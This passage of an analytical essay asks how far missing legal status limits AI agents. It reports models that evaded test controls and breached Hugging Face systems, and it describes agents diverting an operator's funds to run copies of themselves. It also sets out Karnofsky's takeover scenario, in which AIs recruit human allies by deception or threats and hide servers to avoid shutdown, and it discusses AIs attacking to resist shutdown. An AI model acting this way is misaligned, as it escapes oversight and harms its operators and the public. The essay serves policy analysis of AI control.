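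Remote workers need legal status for only part of what they achieve. Maya needed hers to get the $18,000 contract and to claim the last payment, but not to write the code. If the logistics firm had employed her, she would have used it even less from day to day. An employee who orders equipment commits the firm rather than herself, and so would an AI agent in the same job. Nobody seems to have measured how much of remote workers' output depends on their own legal status, so there is no figure for how far the estimates should fall.

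The agent itself certainly lacks these powers, but the estimates are too high only if it also can't get the same results through a person or company that has them. Whether it can depends mostly on its relationship with its operator.

### With an operator, against one and without one

Suppose Maya's agent does everything she used to do for the logistics firm, while her LLC signs the contract and collects the fee. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, recommends a similar division for payments. Whoever deploys an agent would prove their identity at the start, and the agent would count as an automated process, not a customer. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out that AIs have no right to keep what their labour earns, but the agent is just as useful to Maya without that right.

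One legal identity can also cover many agents. Maya could run 100 of them through her LLC and sign 100 contracts worth $1.8 million, which no human freelancer could fulfil alone. But signing them would not increase her savings a hundredfold. If one flaw in the model ruined all 100 systems, the clients would all have claims against one small company. A large company could therefore expand this way more easily.

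Suppose the agent starts spending some of the LLC's money on a project of its own, such as extra servers for copies of itself. The cloud provider sees an ordinary order from a known customer, so the LLC will usually have to pay. For a while this agent can do more than an agent with no operator, because suppliers give it credit based on Maya's name. But Maya could notice the spending on any bank statement, and she can close the server account because it belongs to the LLC. The agent would also struggle to set up a new company in her name if the service asked for a live picture of her face.

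Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* why an owner is unlikely to tolerate this. The company that owns an AI is entitled to all the AI's time and earnings, so the AI has no time off to pursue other goals and no income to fund them. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is also worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner therefore has a reason to switch off or retrain even a moderately disobedient AI, and the law supports that decision.

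An agent with no operator can still do anonymous work for cryptocurrency, trade in small instalments or find a human nominee. Having no operator also makes the agent harder to control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a self-copying agent as having no legal person responsible for it and no central point where anyone could shut it down.

| Function | Agent working for its operator | Agent pursuing other aims through its operator's accounts | Agent with no operator |
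|---|---|---|---|
| Being hired and paid | The operator gets the job and the fee | The operator gets the job, and the agent can divert money only while it has access | Anonymous clients pay in cryptocurrency, or a nominee takes the job and legally owns the pay |
| Contracting | The operator is a party and must perform | The operator usually has to honour the deal, unless the other side should have known that something was wrong | There is no contract unless a human signs and becomes a party |
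| Owning through a company | The operator owns the company that the agent runs | The agent can misuse the operator's company but would struggle to form another | A nominee owns the company, or its legal existence is doubtful |
| Suing | The operator can sue | The operator can sue, and keeps whatever it recovers | Nobody can sue on the agent's behalf, though a nominee can sue on a contract of their own |
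| What the agent loses compared with a remote worker | Very little | Everything, once the operator notices | Most lawful business that depends on credit or trust |

### Work that needs only the operator's status

Missing legal status limits an AI agent least when its work stays inside one firm. A software company already owns the code its agents change and the computers they run on. It doesn't need a new contract each time an agent fixes a bug, and it owes the agent nothing for the repair.

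Research can work the same way. Karnofsky expects the first company with human-level AI to run huge numbers of copies to find more efficient ways of using computers, develop new technologies and make money. If a discovery requires a laboratory or a factory, the company can sign the contracts. Its managers might approve contracts more slowly than the agents propose experiments, but the company's procedures cause that delay, and it would remain if the agents were legal persons.

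This covers much of what makes a digitally confined AI economically important, and perhaps most of what makes it dangerous. Missing legal status hardly changes estimates of how fast AI could improve software or speed up AI research, as long as a company wants the work done.

### Breaking the law without legal status

An AI agent doesn't need the legal capacity to make contracts in order to break into a computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls during internal security tests in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" and that didn't match the goals of the models' assigned tasks.

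Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Police can investigate OpenAI and its staff, but they can't arrest a model. OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

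The incident shows that agents can do serious unlawful things without legal status or instructions to do them. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has to survive alone, because these agents used computing power that OpenAI paid for, under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI could stop the tests.

Theft also gives an agent control of something without ownership. If the agent breaks into a server, the owner can wipe the machine. If it moves stolen money to an exchange that obeys US courts, a judge can freeze the account. The agent has to keep hiding what it takes, which is easier with data such as a password than with physical property such as a warehouse.

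### Karnofsky's human allies

Karnofsky argues that if AIs turned against humanity, they could win through numbers and resources even with roughly human abilities. Earlier writers had imagined an AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky leaves aside whether AIs would turn against humanity.

Karnofsky's calculation assumes that training the AI takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at roughly 5 billion. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

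Humans could respond by switching off the servers, so the AIs would need property where they could operate safely. Karnofsky suggests the AIs might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. The allies would rent servers and acquire property in their own names. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to detect what was happening. AIs could also appear to be working for a company while secretly using its servers for their own purposes.

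Karnofsky's essay covers contracts only briefly, in footnotes. He suggests that human allies could buy things and sign agreements, or that an AI could do so itself with people "willing to make deals". He also suggests that an AI could rent servers by impersonating a customer, since cloud companies don't generally require anyone to turn up in person. He calls his account of how AIs might avoid shutdown speculative.

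Karnofsky's essay never assumes that AIs have legal status, so their lack of it doesn't refute his argument. It does create a risk to which he gives little weight. A human ally would legally own every building and bank account, and could sell them, lose them to creditors or confess to the police. Although the AIs could copy themselves 300 million times, this wouldn't give them more humans they could trust.

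A large population of AIs could recruit many people, watch each one closely and spread property among them. One arrest would then do much less damage than it would to an agent with a single nominee. But with more recruits, there would also be more people who might reveal what they knew.

### Large assets and long commitments

Without access to the courts, an AI agent will find it much harder to grow lawfully once a project involves large sums and long delays. Suppose an agent with no operator has $10 million in cryptocurrency and tries to build a small data centre. The builder needs two years, the electricity company must install a connection before it can sell any power, and the landowner expects a long lease. Each must spend money or turn away other customers, relying on the agent's promises.

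Small instalments can work for selling data or computing power, but they would not be enough here, because a single order for electrical equipment might cost $2 million. A company with the same $10 million could sign the contracts, borrow more against the building and sue anyone who didn't deliver.

A human ally could sign enforceable contracts for the project. But like any nominee, the ally would be more tempted to take the project for themselves as it became more valuable, so the agent would need leverage over them for as long as the lease lasted.

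Borrowed status can also disappear suddenly. Maya can cancel her agent's access, a platform can block the agent, and a bank can close the account. If a client drops Maya, she keeps her savings and legal identity and can look for another client. An agent that was using her accounts for its own purposes could lose its income, money and servers in one afternoon.

These limits matter only while courts and police function and the AI needs other people's cooperation. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs eventually have weapons or control of robots, and a landlord's right to end the lease would then do little to stop them. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if humans and AIs agreed by contract not to destroy each other and one side broke the agreement, nobody would be left to sue. Missing legal status could therefore slow an AI down while it gathers resources, but it wouldn't protect anyone afterwards.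 Alexander and Caviola accept that a powerful enough AI might accumulate wealth and power even without legal rights.

### The resource constraint thesis

The "resource constraint thesis" in *How to Count AIs* gives a more general reason to think that the law can limit agents. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and it can't run at all without computing power. Whoever controls those resources therefore has leverage over what the agent does.

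Copying the agent doesn't remove this constraint. The files that make up a model do nothing until a computer runs them, and the paper compares them to DNA in a test tube. The computer is in a building, and it normally belongs to a person or company with a name and address. A court can order that owner to stop running the agent, even if it can't punish the agent itself.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Developers would have to report certain serious events that occur outside structured testing, so an intrusion that began in a test might not count. Shutting down a developer's own servers would also do little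 to stop a copy running on someone else's.

Computing power is unusually easy to buy without an enforceable promise, because an agent can pay for it by the hour. If a server costs $20 an hour, the agent needs $480 to run it for a day, but it doesn't need credit. The law's leverage over the agent therefore comes more from the seller's obligation to obey the courts than from the agent's inability to make a contract.

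Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect this leverage to increase if AIs do business through their proposed A-corps, companies that humans own and AIs run. Sellers would prefer to deal with A-corps, which they could sue, and a copy without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked". They are describing a world in which A-corps are common. At present, an agent can look for a seller that doesn't know or care who its customer is.

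The authors accept that the market wouldn't solve this alone. An agent might present false credentials, and a seller might be an accomplice or prefer not to ask. They want businesses to be required to check an agent's credentials and to share liability if they don't. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes that agents present a credential when they obtain computing power, payment or data. It predicts that the scheme would prevent more harm as the share of registered agents rises, so the scheme would be weaker if it began only after unregistered agents had become widespread.

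The constraint is probably strongest for an AI that needs a large data centre, because there are relatively few of these and their owners are easy to find. It is much weaker for a model that runs on ordinary hardware. The agent could choose among many sellers in different countries or use computers it had broken into, and a court can order an owner to switch off a machine only after someone has found it.

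### An AI can't go to prison

The remote-worker comparison can also lead to underestimates of what an AI agent could do. Most remote workers don't steal from their clients, partly because they could go to prison or lose their savings in a lawsuit. What they achieve through honest work doesn't include what some of them could take if they had no reason to fear the law. An AI agent can't go to prison and has no savings of its own to lose.

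The North Korean IT workers are the nearest human equivalent, and US police had much less chance of reaching them than of reaching their American helpers. An agent with no operator might not even have a government behind it for other countries to pressure.

Suing the operator only partly makes up for this. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare an agent to a Walmart employee who breaks the law. A court can hold the employee liable, and she knows her own plans and can decide not to carry them out. An operator may know nothing about its agent's plans. Alexander and Caviola suggest that a judge could act on a lawbreaking AI directly by barring it from computing power, which might influence it even if it can't feel fear.

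Salib and Goldstein doubt that penalties would deter an advanced AI whose goals conflict with ours. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it, and a human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more points by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with a further penalty changes nothing, because it already expects people to shut it down.

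The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. Their conclusion about penalties seems too strong for an agent that its operator finds useful. Such an agent might run for years if it behaved well, so the threat of losing access could still affect what it does. The conclusion better fits an agent that already faces replacement or has escaped its operator's control.

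Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. People could then promise an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease, for example, and continued trade could become worth more to both sides than an attack. Under present law, they write, such a bargain is "unenforceable at best". *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests a way to make one enforceable without changing the law. A human would hold the contract for the AI's benefit and could sue if the other side broke it. The AI would have to trust that human, which is also the weakness of using a nominee.

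*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) accepts that denying AIs legal personhood reduces the legal paperwork needed to switch them off, but warns that an advanced AI may cooperate less with people who can delete it whenever they like. The paper also argues that the law could allow an off-switch even for an AI with rights, because courts already balance one party's rights against another's.
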